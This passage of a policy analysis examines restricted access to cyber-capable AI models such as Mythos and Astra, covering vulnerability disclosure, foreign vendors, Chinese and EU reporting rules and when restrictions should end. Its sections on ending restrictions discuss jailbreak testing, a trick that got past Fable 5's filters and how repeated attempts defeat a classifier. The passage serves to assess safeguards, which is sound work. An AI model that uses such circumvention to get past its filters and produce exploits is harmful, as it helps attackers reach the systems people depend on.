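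The simplest safeguard would require an agency that gets a model through a defender-first programme to tell vendors about every serious flaw it finds, within a fixed time and without a vote on keeping it secret. The charter's exemption for flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly suggests that American agencies could accept this without a new law. Anthropic could check compliance against its records of requests to Mythos models on its own servers. It might not be able to see requests made on a classified network, so an inspector general or a congressional committee would have to check those instead.

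The agency could also use separate accounts for defence and attack. Matishak (2026), in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*, reports that the NSA's reorganisation in July restored its hacking unit as a distinct part of the agency. This may make the accounts easier to separate. A defensive account could be limited to the agency's own networks and the software they run. But an analyst who finds a Windows flaw through that account can still describe it to a colleague in the hacking unit, so separate accounts achieve little without the duty to report.

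A government that wants a model for attack should get it under a separate contract, and the developer should say publicly that such contracts exist. Foreign partners might still object, but they would at least know that a defensive programme was only defensive. A developer may find it hard to insist on these terms when the same government can halt its releases, as it did in June.

Published statistics would let outsiders see whether the rules work. An annual report could give the number of flaws found with commercial models, how many were disclosed and how many kept secret, and how long agencies kept those before disclosing them. An adversary would learn very little from these totals. Agencies should also review the flaws they keep more than once a year. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, calls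 for a time limit on any retention. For flaws in widely used software, a review every 30 days would match the time Anthropic now gives vendors to fix the most serious ones.

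## Foreign vendors and software from rival states

Most large programs contain code from several countries. OpenBSD is a Canadian project, the lead developer of curl lives in Sweden, and Igor Pavlov, a Russian, writes 7-Zip, a file-compression program found on many Windows machines. If a defender-first programme helped only American maintainers, American users would still be exposed to the flaws in all this code.

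Reporting a flaw to a developer in a rival state can protect people targeted by attackers from that state. In September 2024 the security company Trend Micro caught attackers, probably Russian criminals, using a previously unknown flaw in 7-Zip against Ukrainian government bodies and companies. The flaw let a file inside an archive avoid the warning that Windows normally shows before opening a download. Trend Micro told 7-Zip's Russian developer, Igor Pavlov, who released a fix on 30 November.

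### What the allies got

Britain's AISI was the only non-American organisation in Project Glasswing's initial group, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reports that the absence of any EU-based body led to concern that the bloc would be left exposed. People at Anthropic apparently shared this concern. A source close to the company, quoted in The Indian Express' *Risk posed by Mythos*, said people there believed that "allied democracies need access to defence capabilities".

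Japan sought access to Mythos Preview through the US Treasury. Its three largest banks met Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, on 12 May, and Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the Japanese government had also asked Washington to give them access. Bessent promised access within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. Meanwhile, Japan's financial regulator urged institutions to prepare for AI-driven attacks, if necessary by shutting systems down. By early June the government and some banks had Mythos Preview. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* adds that major banks had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

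South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, joined Glasswing on 3 June. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* relays a Financial Times report that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were joining too. The government had also agreed to join an OpenAI cybersecurity programme, according to 경향신문's *앤트로픽, AI 보안모델 ‘미토스’ 접속기관 확대···한국 정부와 삼성·SK 등 포함*. 머니투데이's *앤트로픽 '글래스윙' 150곳 확대…KISA 참여한다* (2026) says the expansion was reportedly delayed because it needed American approval. Bessent's promise also suggests that the American government has a say in access, since a treasury secretary doesn't usually announce who may use a private company's product.

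Nine days after KISA joined, the June directive cut off every user of Mythos 5 because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that the order had stalled South Korea's participation and that officials were still trying to establish the facts. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures shouldn't discriminate against international partners (VPNCentral, *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*).

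Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to regain access. In July, after the US government had lifted its export controls, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access beyond the US organisations approved in June, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

Reports conflict on whether India has access to Mythos. The Indian Express reported on 7 June that several government agencies, including CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, were understood to have received it. But on 13 July India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said talks with Anthropic and the US authorities were continuing. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) reports that CERT-In was meanwhile testing software with other models, which supposedly offered 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. The report doesn't explain how this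 figure was measured.

CERT-In got the model later in the year but used it only for small experiments. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* quotes an official as saying that the agency was wary of sending sensitive data to servers it didn't control. A foreign government therefore has to consider both what it reveals by using the model and whether Washington might withdraw it. Reports that the NSA was using Mythos to attack foreign networks probably increased that caution.

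The EU waited longest for access. Anthropic offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, and the two sides then argued for months about its type and scope. In June, Info.sk reported that they had yet to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Britain's AISI didn't get it either.

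By then, anyone in Europe could download GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only about a week after its release. It isn't clear whether this version included the advanced cyber abilities that OpenAI reserved for a small group.

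ENISA's wait probably did less harm than an equally long wait for a major software vendor. The agency advises and coordinates, and Europeans who use Windows or Firefox still got the fixes that Microsoft and Mozilla made with Mythos Preview. European companies that write their own software had more to lose from waiting. Anthropic hasn't named the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't tell how many of these companies it admitted.

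### Four ways to handle a flaw in a rival's product

Vendors in rival states can't expect to get the model. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to sell to companies more than half owned by entities in China or other countries it doesn't serve, and OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China or Russia. But a Glasswing partner can search Chinese open-source code, or a Russian program it uses, and must then decide what to do with any flaw it finds.

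| Choice | Users outside the vendor's country | Users in the vendor's country |
|---|---|---|
| Report it to the vendor | Safer once they install the fix, but at risk if the vendor's government learns of the flaw and exploits it first | Safer once they install the fix |
| Report it through a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The same, with a better chance of a reply | The same |
| Keep it secret | Exposed to anyone else who finds it | Exposed to anyone else who finds it |
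| Give it to the finder's government | May get a warning, or stay exposed if an agency keeps the flaw | Exposed, possibly to attacks by that government |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a separate policy for vendors in China or Russia. If Anthropic applies its general rules, it will give a Chinese maintainer the same report and deadline as a Canadian one, and bring in an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply. OpenAI's preference for publishing only with the vendor's agreement is riskier here, because a vendor under pressure from its government could delay publication while officials exploit the flaw.

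A coordinator can find the right person to contact and hide the finder's identity, which may help when a vendor is suspicious for political reasons. Sanctions can also make direct contact awkward. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Even with a coordinator, the vendor learns about the flaw, and its government may too.

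A country gains little from fixing flaws in software that hardly anyone outside a rival state uses, so it is most tempted to keep those flaws secret. Doing so would still leave hospitals and banks in the rival state exposed to criminals. It would also give Chinese researchers a reason not to report flaws in American software, and far more people worldwide depend on Windows than on any comparable Chinese program.

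Reporting the flaw to a purely defensive government agency could protect people at home. CISA, for example, could tell American companies to disconnect a vulnerable Chinese camera. If the NSA received the report, the flaw would enter the equities process, and the NSA could argue for keeping it secret. A developer that routinely gave flaws to a government would lose the trust of foreign vendors, who would reasonably wonder what else it had found and hadn't reported to them.

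### China's 48-hour rule

A Chinese regulation that took effect on 1 September 2021 makes reporting to a Chinese vendor harder to justify. A company that provides a network product, which covers most software and connected hardware, must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a vulnerability within 48 hours of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no fix exists. The company must also repair the flaw promptly and help its users. The regulation restricts publication before a fix and forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

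The regulation requires product makers to report flaws and only encourages others to, although SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes the duty as covering researchers too. Those who are only encouraged to report can still face consequences for not reporting promptly. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the American Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used logging library. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't informed it promptly.

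*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies, and that part of the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations, can get them. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* suggested that an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups probably reflected the regulation's first full year. This circumstantial evidence shows that Chinese hackers have access to the reports and have used more zero-days, but not that any particular attack began with a mandatory report.

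The regulation adds more danger the longer a vendor takes to publish a patch. If the vendor takes 14 days, officials know about the flaw for about 12 days before other outsiders can learn of it by studying the patch. If the vendor takes 90 days, officials have a head start of 88 days. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws would limit this head start more than its old deadline did, provided that Anthropic publishes on time.

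A finder could also send only a written description of the flaw, without a working exploit, as Microsoft now does for Chinese members of its early-warning programme. That gives officials less to work with, but an agency with a model like Mythos Preview could probably write the exploit itself.

The regulation may also affect Western vendors. It applies to companies that provide products within China, and some Glasswing partners do a great deal of business there. A partner that uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product could, in principle, have to tell the Chinese ministry before it tells most of its customers. Whether it must probably depends on which of its subsidiaries provides the product in China.

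### The EU's reporting duties

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began to apply on 11 September 2026, the day after the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5. A manufacturer that sells software or connected devices in the EU, wherever it is based, must report a vulnerability in its product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA.

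The EU's first reporting deadline is shorter than China's, but its law covers far fewer flaws. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic, the EU law would cover only the two that attackers are known to have used. China's regulation would have required each manufacturer to report every one in its products, whether or not anybody had used it.

European governments could also misuse the reports they receive. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter objecting to an early version of the European rule. They feared that governments would collect details of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence agencies could use. The final law lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries on security grounds. This means fewer copies of the report, but someone in government still learns about the flaw before it is fixed. By the time it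 is reported, though, attackers are already using the flaw, so it is no longer fully secret.

From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to the component's maintainer. The Act makes no exception for maintainers in China or Russia, so a European company that used Mythos to check its product could be legally required to report a flaw to a Chinese maintainer.

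### Tulongfeng

The Chinese company 360 Security Technology announced its own AI system for finding software flaws, Tulongfeng, on 24 June. It runs several AI agents that combine Chinese models with security tools. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, admitted that China's models were 20–30% behind in basic ability, but said the country could not wait for them to catch up. He warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws with such models while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. 360 also announced Yitianzhen, a companion system for automated defence.

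The Chinese company 360 claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters couldn't verify either number, according to *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (The Straits Times, 2026). 360 may have submitted only some of its findings, so the low share doesn't show that the others were wrong.

Outsiders can check a little more of what 360 said in April about an earlier multi-agent system. The company claimed the system had found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, including one in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years and that an agent found within minutes. It also claimed a Windows kernel flaw, but SecurityWeek points out that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with that discovery. 360 might have found the flaw independently, as often happens now,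 but Microsoft's credits don't support its claim.

Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese hacking, thought 360's system was significant but didn't yet match the reasoning Anthropic describes in Mythos. He compared it to Big Sleep, a Google system that speeds up separate stages of the search for vulnerabilities rather than working entirely on its own. He made this assessment before Tulongfeng launched and relied largely on 360's announcements, so it isn't a test of the current system.

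It is also unclear whether Tulongfeng serves only defenders. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Washington and Beijing both present their systems as defensive, but Zhou said that such AI could also help China gain an offensive advantage. An earlier case gives foreign vendors reason to worry. In 2018 a 360 researcher won a prize at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, for an iPhone exploit. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that, according to American officials, the Chinese government had used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw.

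### Towards national programmes

The June suspension pushed some allies towards building their own systems. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls in South Korea to develop a domestic model and to use the country's place in the chip industry as leverage. A month later, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) described a government push to control the systems that defend the country's critical infrastructure.

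In June the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which it said "delivers frontier capability without the risk of export controls". SC Media explains that the system divides work among several models and switches to others if one becomes unavailable. This protects customers when a government restricts a single model, as happened in June, but only if other good models are available. Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra equals Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning benchmarks, which provide little evidence of how well it writes exploits.

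Several national programmes could make shared software safer than one American programme would, because different models and different people find different flaws. An ally with its own model would also depend less on decisions made in Washington. But a smaller country may spend heavily on a model that is weaker than the ones it could otherwise borrow, and a national programme has less reason to check code that matters mainly to foreigners.

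The benefit depends on whether each country sends what it finds to the people who can fix it. Since May, Anthropic has allowed Glasswing partners to share findings with outside maintainers and regulators, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Under the Chinese regulation, 360 can report an Office flaw to Microsoft. If it finds a flaw in an open-source library, it can tell the library's foreign maintainers but apparently not the foreign coordinators who would normally warn other affected vendors. The maintainers would have to arrange those warnings themselves.

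## When restricted access should end

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe restricted access as a step toward wider release, but neither seems to have published a measurable condition for ending the restrictions.

### What the developers have said

In April, Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted users to deploy Mythos-class models at scale, but that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. On 22 May, it wrote that it needed "far stronger safeguards". On 2 June, it said it still had to develop "highly robust" safeguards that would stop misuse without blocking legitimate work. A week later, when it released Fable 5, it called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

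Anthropic didn't say what had changed in those seven days. It did publish evidence for its decision, including more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak. But it hadn't said beforehand that this was the standard, and a company that sets its standard after seeing the results is very unlikely to fail it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The framework lets OpenAI release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

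OpenAI was vaguer about when it would extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities beyond the first testers. Forlini reports that the company would watch how the model performed with those testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident of "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse. OpenAI gave no figure for either. Two months later, Astra still refused to write exploits for Blue users.

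Later statements are no more exact. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on the company's public models still blocked most cyber work, but gave no test or date for relaxing them. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", despite all the flaws Glasswing's partners had found, but it didn't say what reduction would be sufficient.

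### What ended in June

Fable 5 gave the public Mythos-class general ability nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, but only vetted defenders had permissive access for cyber work. A spokesperson quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* said the two versions differed in "what our safeguards will allow", not in what the model could do.

Anthropic's condition for release was strong safeguards, which make a model safe to release by blocking exploit writing. Meeting that condition could therefore give the public access to the model, but not its help with writing exploits. In August Anthropic called Fable 5 "the first step", but its later steps gave more access only to vetted users and to customers of products with limited outputs. It seems to have named no condition under which the public would get help with exploits.

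The defender-only period has ended for some abilities but not others. For finding flaws in source code, it ended in July, when Anthropic let anyone use Opus 5, which finds them nearly as well as Mythos 5. For writing browser exploits at Mythos Preview's level, it ended in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Vetted defenders still have newer models that are better than any open model at writing exploits and carrying out long attacks.

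Anthropic said Glasswing was meant to give defenders time before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. By that description, the first such period is over.

### A test of the safeguards

A developer could announce before a release what its safeguards must withstand. For example, it might require that skilled testers with 500 hours and a fixed budget be unable to get the model to produce a working exploit for a well-protected program. It might also require that the filters block no more than 1% of ordinary programming requests, since a filter that blocked everything would pass the first test.

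AISI, CAISI or the AI evaluation nonprofit METR could run the test, but only if the developer gave them access to the model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Help Net Security reports that AISI and METR did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. If a test determines when restricted access ends, the developer shouldn't be able to choose whether outsiders take part.

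The release of Fable 5 shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking the new models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Three days after the release, the government halted access over a narrower trick. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* later reported that every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the trick gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed on a threshold for deciding whether it mattered.

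Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Monitoring ought to catch the account before then, so the test should also check whether it does. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet.

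Developers can also game a test they write themselves by training the safeguards on similar requests. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts, and outsiders can't tell how difficult those attempts were. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating, which would make results easier to compare.

### A comparable model without controls

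Once attackers can download a model that writes exploits as well as the restricted one, withholding the restricted model from defenders protects very few people. To decide whether to end restricted access on these grounds, somebody would compare the two models on exploit writing and long simulated attacks. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, but the comparison also requires access to the restricted one, so AISI and CAISI are well placed to make it.

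The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. GLM-5.3 almost equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but trailed closed models on Irregular's longer attack scenarios. A developer could cite whichever result suited it, Irregular's to keep its restrictions or ExploitBench's to gain more customers, so the tests need to be public before the open model appears. Even then, nobody would notice if a government had secretly built or stolen a comparable model.

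An open model that matches a restricted one justifies opening access only up to the open model's level. GLM-5.3 was a reason to let more people write exploits at Mythos Preview's level, but much less of a reason to lift the filters on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could have relaxed the filters on an older model instead. That would probably still have helped some unskilled attackers, because a hosted model is easier to use than a downloaded one, but this advantage shrinks as open models become easier to run.

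### Fewer serious findings

The best evidence that early access had made software safer would be a fall in the number of serious flaws that new models find. An AI developer could search the same well-maintained programs with each new model and count the serious, verified flaws found per $10,000 of computing. The programs' maintainers, who receive the reports, could check the count.

The count may not stay low, because a search that finds little may show only that one model has reached its limit. In November, Help Net Security quoted Brian Grinstead of Mozilla as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. That same month, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA.

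Developers also keep writing new code. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks told Help Net Security that the number of vulnerabilities catalogued each year had risen over a decade from around 6,500 to more than 48,000, mostly before AI played much part. He expects the rise to continue as people build more software. If he is right, serious findings may never become rare in programs that change quickly. Counting only flaws in code more than a year old would partly solve this.

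A developer could lower the count of new serious flaws by searching less thoroughly, choosing programs that others had already checked, or rating flaws as minor. The count can also be low while many flaws the model found earlier remain dangerous because users haven't installed the fixes. Restricted access should therefore end only when the model finds few new flaws and few old ones remain unfixed. Meeting both conditions would still be weak evidence that neglected libraries, which may be easier to attack, are safe.

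### A fixed period

A fixed end date for restricted access is easy to check and gives vendors a reason to hurry, but it takes no account of how much they have repaired. If Anthropic had set a six-month limit in April, it would have expired on 7 October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that by then 33 organisations and Anthropic's own searches had found about 135,000 vulnerabilities, and just over 9,300 patches had been released, or roughly one for every 15 vulnerabilities. A patch can fix several vulnerabilities, but most of the vulnerabilities were probably still open.

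A developer could restart a fixed period of restricted access by releasing a slightly better model under a new name, and vendors that are slow to patch would lobby for extensions. The linux-distros mailing list's 14-day limit on keeping flaws secret works partly because it covers individual flaws, often with a fix already available. For a whole model, a fixed date would work better as a review deadline, by which the developer must either widen access or publish its reasons for waiting.

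### A leak

If somebody leaks a flaw that is under embargo, the embargo usually ends, but a developer can often cut off leaked access to a model. In April, a few outsiders got access to Mythos Preview and used it to make websites. If Anthropic had responded by releasing the model to everyone, it would have given everyone the access those few outsiders had.

The right response depends on what leaked. A developer should close a stolen account. If a list of flaws is stolen, the developer should warn the maintainers at once and publish workarounds for users. If someone posts the model's weights publicly, attackers can run the model without controls, so there is little reason to keep restricting it.

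Often only the developer can confirm a leak, and it may prefer not to investigate closely. Bloomberg reported the April incident two weeks after it began. If any leak automatically ended the restriction, developers would have more reason to hide one, and a partner that wanted the model to become public could share its login.

### One decision under each trigger

Suppose a developer plans to restrict a model for six months. After four months, another company publishes an open-weight model that finds just as many flaws in source code but almost never produces a working exploit. Such a gap is plausible, since Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* notes that the best models could spot flaws before they could reliably exploit them.

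| Trigger | Is it met? | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards pass a stated test | The open model makes no difference | Release the model with filters if they pass, otherwise wait |
| Comparable model without controls | Only for finding flaws | Let everyone search code, but keep exploit writing restricted |
| Serious findings become rare | Probably not, since more people are now searching | Keep both restricted |
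| Fixed period expires | Not for two months | Keep both restricted, then open both |
| Leak | No | Change nothing |

The best of these choices is to let everyone search for flaws but keep restricting exploit writing. Attackers can already download a tool that finds the flaws, so blocking searches mainly hurts defenders outside the programme. Working exploits are still scarce, so restricting exploit writing gives people time to install fixes. The fixed period would open searches too late and might open exploit writing too early. Waiting for findings to become rare would be worse, because the open model would produce more findings, prolonging the restriction just when outsiders most needed help.

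The choice would send maintainers even more reports, and skilled attackers could write exploits by hand for flaws the open model found. The developer should therefore help vetted maintainers with exploits at the same time, so they can tell which flaws to fix first. It should also confirm that the open model is as good at finding flaws by testing it on code written after its training, which it can't have memorised.

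### A new period with each model

Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November, on average 72 days apart. Open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, so Anthropic releases one or two newer models before attackers can download a model as capable as the first. If each model stays restricted until open-weight models match it, at least one model is always restricted.

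Anthropic expected the problem to return, writing in June that this would "not be the last time". Its October tiers also cover future models, so the programme will outlast any single model. Even American government security teams must pass its checks, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that those using Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud must meet further eligibility requirements.

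HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company has postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation from November to January. Anthropic first wants to protect its models' weights better and raise its alignment standards. The delay may give vendors a few more weeks to repair flaws, but competitors don't have to wait.

There is a good case for always restricting the newest model. The results from Firefox suggest that each generation finds flaws the last one missed, so vendors benefit from searching with each new model before others can use it. If developers open up the previous generation's abilities each time, other defenders stay only one generation behind. Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders", and a repeated head start is one way to achieve it.

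But the advantage would go mainly to the defenders a developer had chosen. Axios notes that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. According to unwire.hk, the consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. This is a partner's own account, but even a much smaller time saving would matter to a company that has to wait for every new model.

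Repeated head starts also do little good if repairs can't keep up. If a maintainer is still working through Mythos Preview's reports when Mythos 5.2 arrives, the list of unfixed flaws grows, and so does the damage a thief could do by stealing it from the company that holds it.

Always restricting the newest model is defensible only if each of its abilities eventually becomes available to everyone who can use it for defence. Anthropic has done this for finding flaws in source code, but not for writing exploits. A reasonable rule would require the developer to open access to an ability once attackers have an equivalent without access controls, and to publish its reasons every six months for any restriction it keeps. Some restrictions could last longer. For example, few people need to test attacks on a working power grid, so a developer can vet them individually.

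## Commercial motives

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models and also decide how long to restrict them. A restriction that protects the public can also bring the model's developer publicity, sales of security products, large customers, a high price and favour with governments.

### Credits and prices

Project Glasswing's first partners could use Mythos Preview largely for free, because Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits. For use beyond the credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Reading ten million tokens and writing one million would therefore cost $375, and the full $100 million would pay for about 267,000 jobs of that size.

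According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, the public Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, twice as much as Opus 4.8, so Mythos Preview was five times as expensive as Opus 4.8. A company can charge more for a model that has no rival, and if computing power is short, it may prefer a few customers who pay a lot. A White House official mentioned such a shortage in April, but Anthropic denied it.

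A simpler explanation is that a larger model costs more to run. The extra charge for the restricted model also disappeared. AllMind, which builds on Anthropic's models, reports in its *Anthropic IPO Preview* that by September the restricted Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50. If Anthropic had wanted to profit from scarcity, it would probably have charged more for Mythos.

The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it pays only for the computing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $100 million in credits would cost about $55 million, and less if the 55% includes the cost of training models. Either amount is less than 0.2% of the $33.24 billion in revenue for the first nine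 months of 2026 that *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes from CNBC.

### Large customers and security products

The credits may attract customers who are worth more to Anthropic than the credits cost. $100 million divided equally among the first 50 or so organisations is about $2 million each. The Indian Express reports that about 1,900 customers brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September. A partner that used its whole share would therefore have used as much as one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and would have built its security work around the model before it had to pay.

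But any sensible list of defenders would include Apple, Google and Microsoft, because billions of people use their software. Anthropic also supports people who will probably never be large customers, with $4 million in donations, $35 million in later credits and a free scanner for open-source projects. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be a case where Anthropic turned down the maker of an important program and accepted a company that spent more but whose software mattered less.

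OpenAI is more open about wanting these customers. In September, Forlini reported that the company regarded defensive security as a vital source of income, and that selling it was one of the main tasks of Dali Rajic, its new head of revenue. On the same day, OpenAI said it would limit Astra's advanced cyber features to a few testers, which probably reduced its revenue at first. Its $1 billion programme for defenders, announced two days later, could create future customers while helping water companies that can't afford the tools.

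Claude Security gives Anthropic another way to profit from restricting a model. In August, the product let companies on the Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their code when most of them couldn't use the model directly. Companies with direct access would have had less reason to buy the scanner. However, giving companies only the scanner's output also makes misuse harder. In October, Anthropic gave many of the same security teams direct access, so if it had restricted the model to protect scanner sales, it did so only briefly.

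### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known accusation in April. Shivam's *From defence tool to risk factor* quotes him as dismissing some of the concern about Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he was speaking to the podcaster Ashlee Vance and compared Anthropic to someone who threatens to drop a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry used safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader release.

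The figure in Altman's joke is the amount Anthropic was giving away in credits, so the first partners got access mostly free. Altman has also issued frightening warnings about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

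OpenAI had announced its own cyber model for verified defenders about a week before the press reported Altman's remark. By May it was giving GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, and in September it restricted Astra even more tightly. This suggests OpenAI came to see a similar danger. But it may also have noticed how much attention Anthropic got, so its policy change doesn't prove Altman wrong about Anthropic's motives.

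Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Altman directly. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had already told The New York Times that Glasswing was meant "to raise awareness" as well as to give defenders a head start. Publicity was therefore part of the plan, though defenders also need to know about a danger to prepare for it. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) in June that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. She told CNBC that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which companies compete to provide useful technology with good protections. On that view, safety and sales support each other.

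Some sceptics had no competing model to sell. *The Mythos opportunity*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, which favours faster technological progress, described the restriction as part theatre and part genuine alarm. Daniel Stenberg based his doubts on a test of his own project, curl, in which Mythos Preview seemed no better than earlier tools.

Britain's AISI, which doesn't sell models, confirmed much of the capability in its tests. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated takeover of a company network, so Anthropic hadn't invented the danger to attract attention. But within weeks GPT-5.5 did about as well on AISI's expert tasks, and OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards. Anthropic could perhaps have done the same with Mythos Preview if its safeguards had been ready, so the tests support its claim about the model better than its decision to give access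 to such a small group.

### The stock-market listing

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a proposed first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) puts the company's valuation in the preceding funding round at $965 billion. The day after the announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, and a week later it released Fable 5.

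News that governments and large companies wanted a model too dangerous for the public could well appeal to investors. However, the dates alone are weak evidence of a commercial motive, because Anthropic didn't fully control when Glasswing expanded. It had planned to expand the program in April, when the White House objected, and it then spent several weeks consulting officials.

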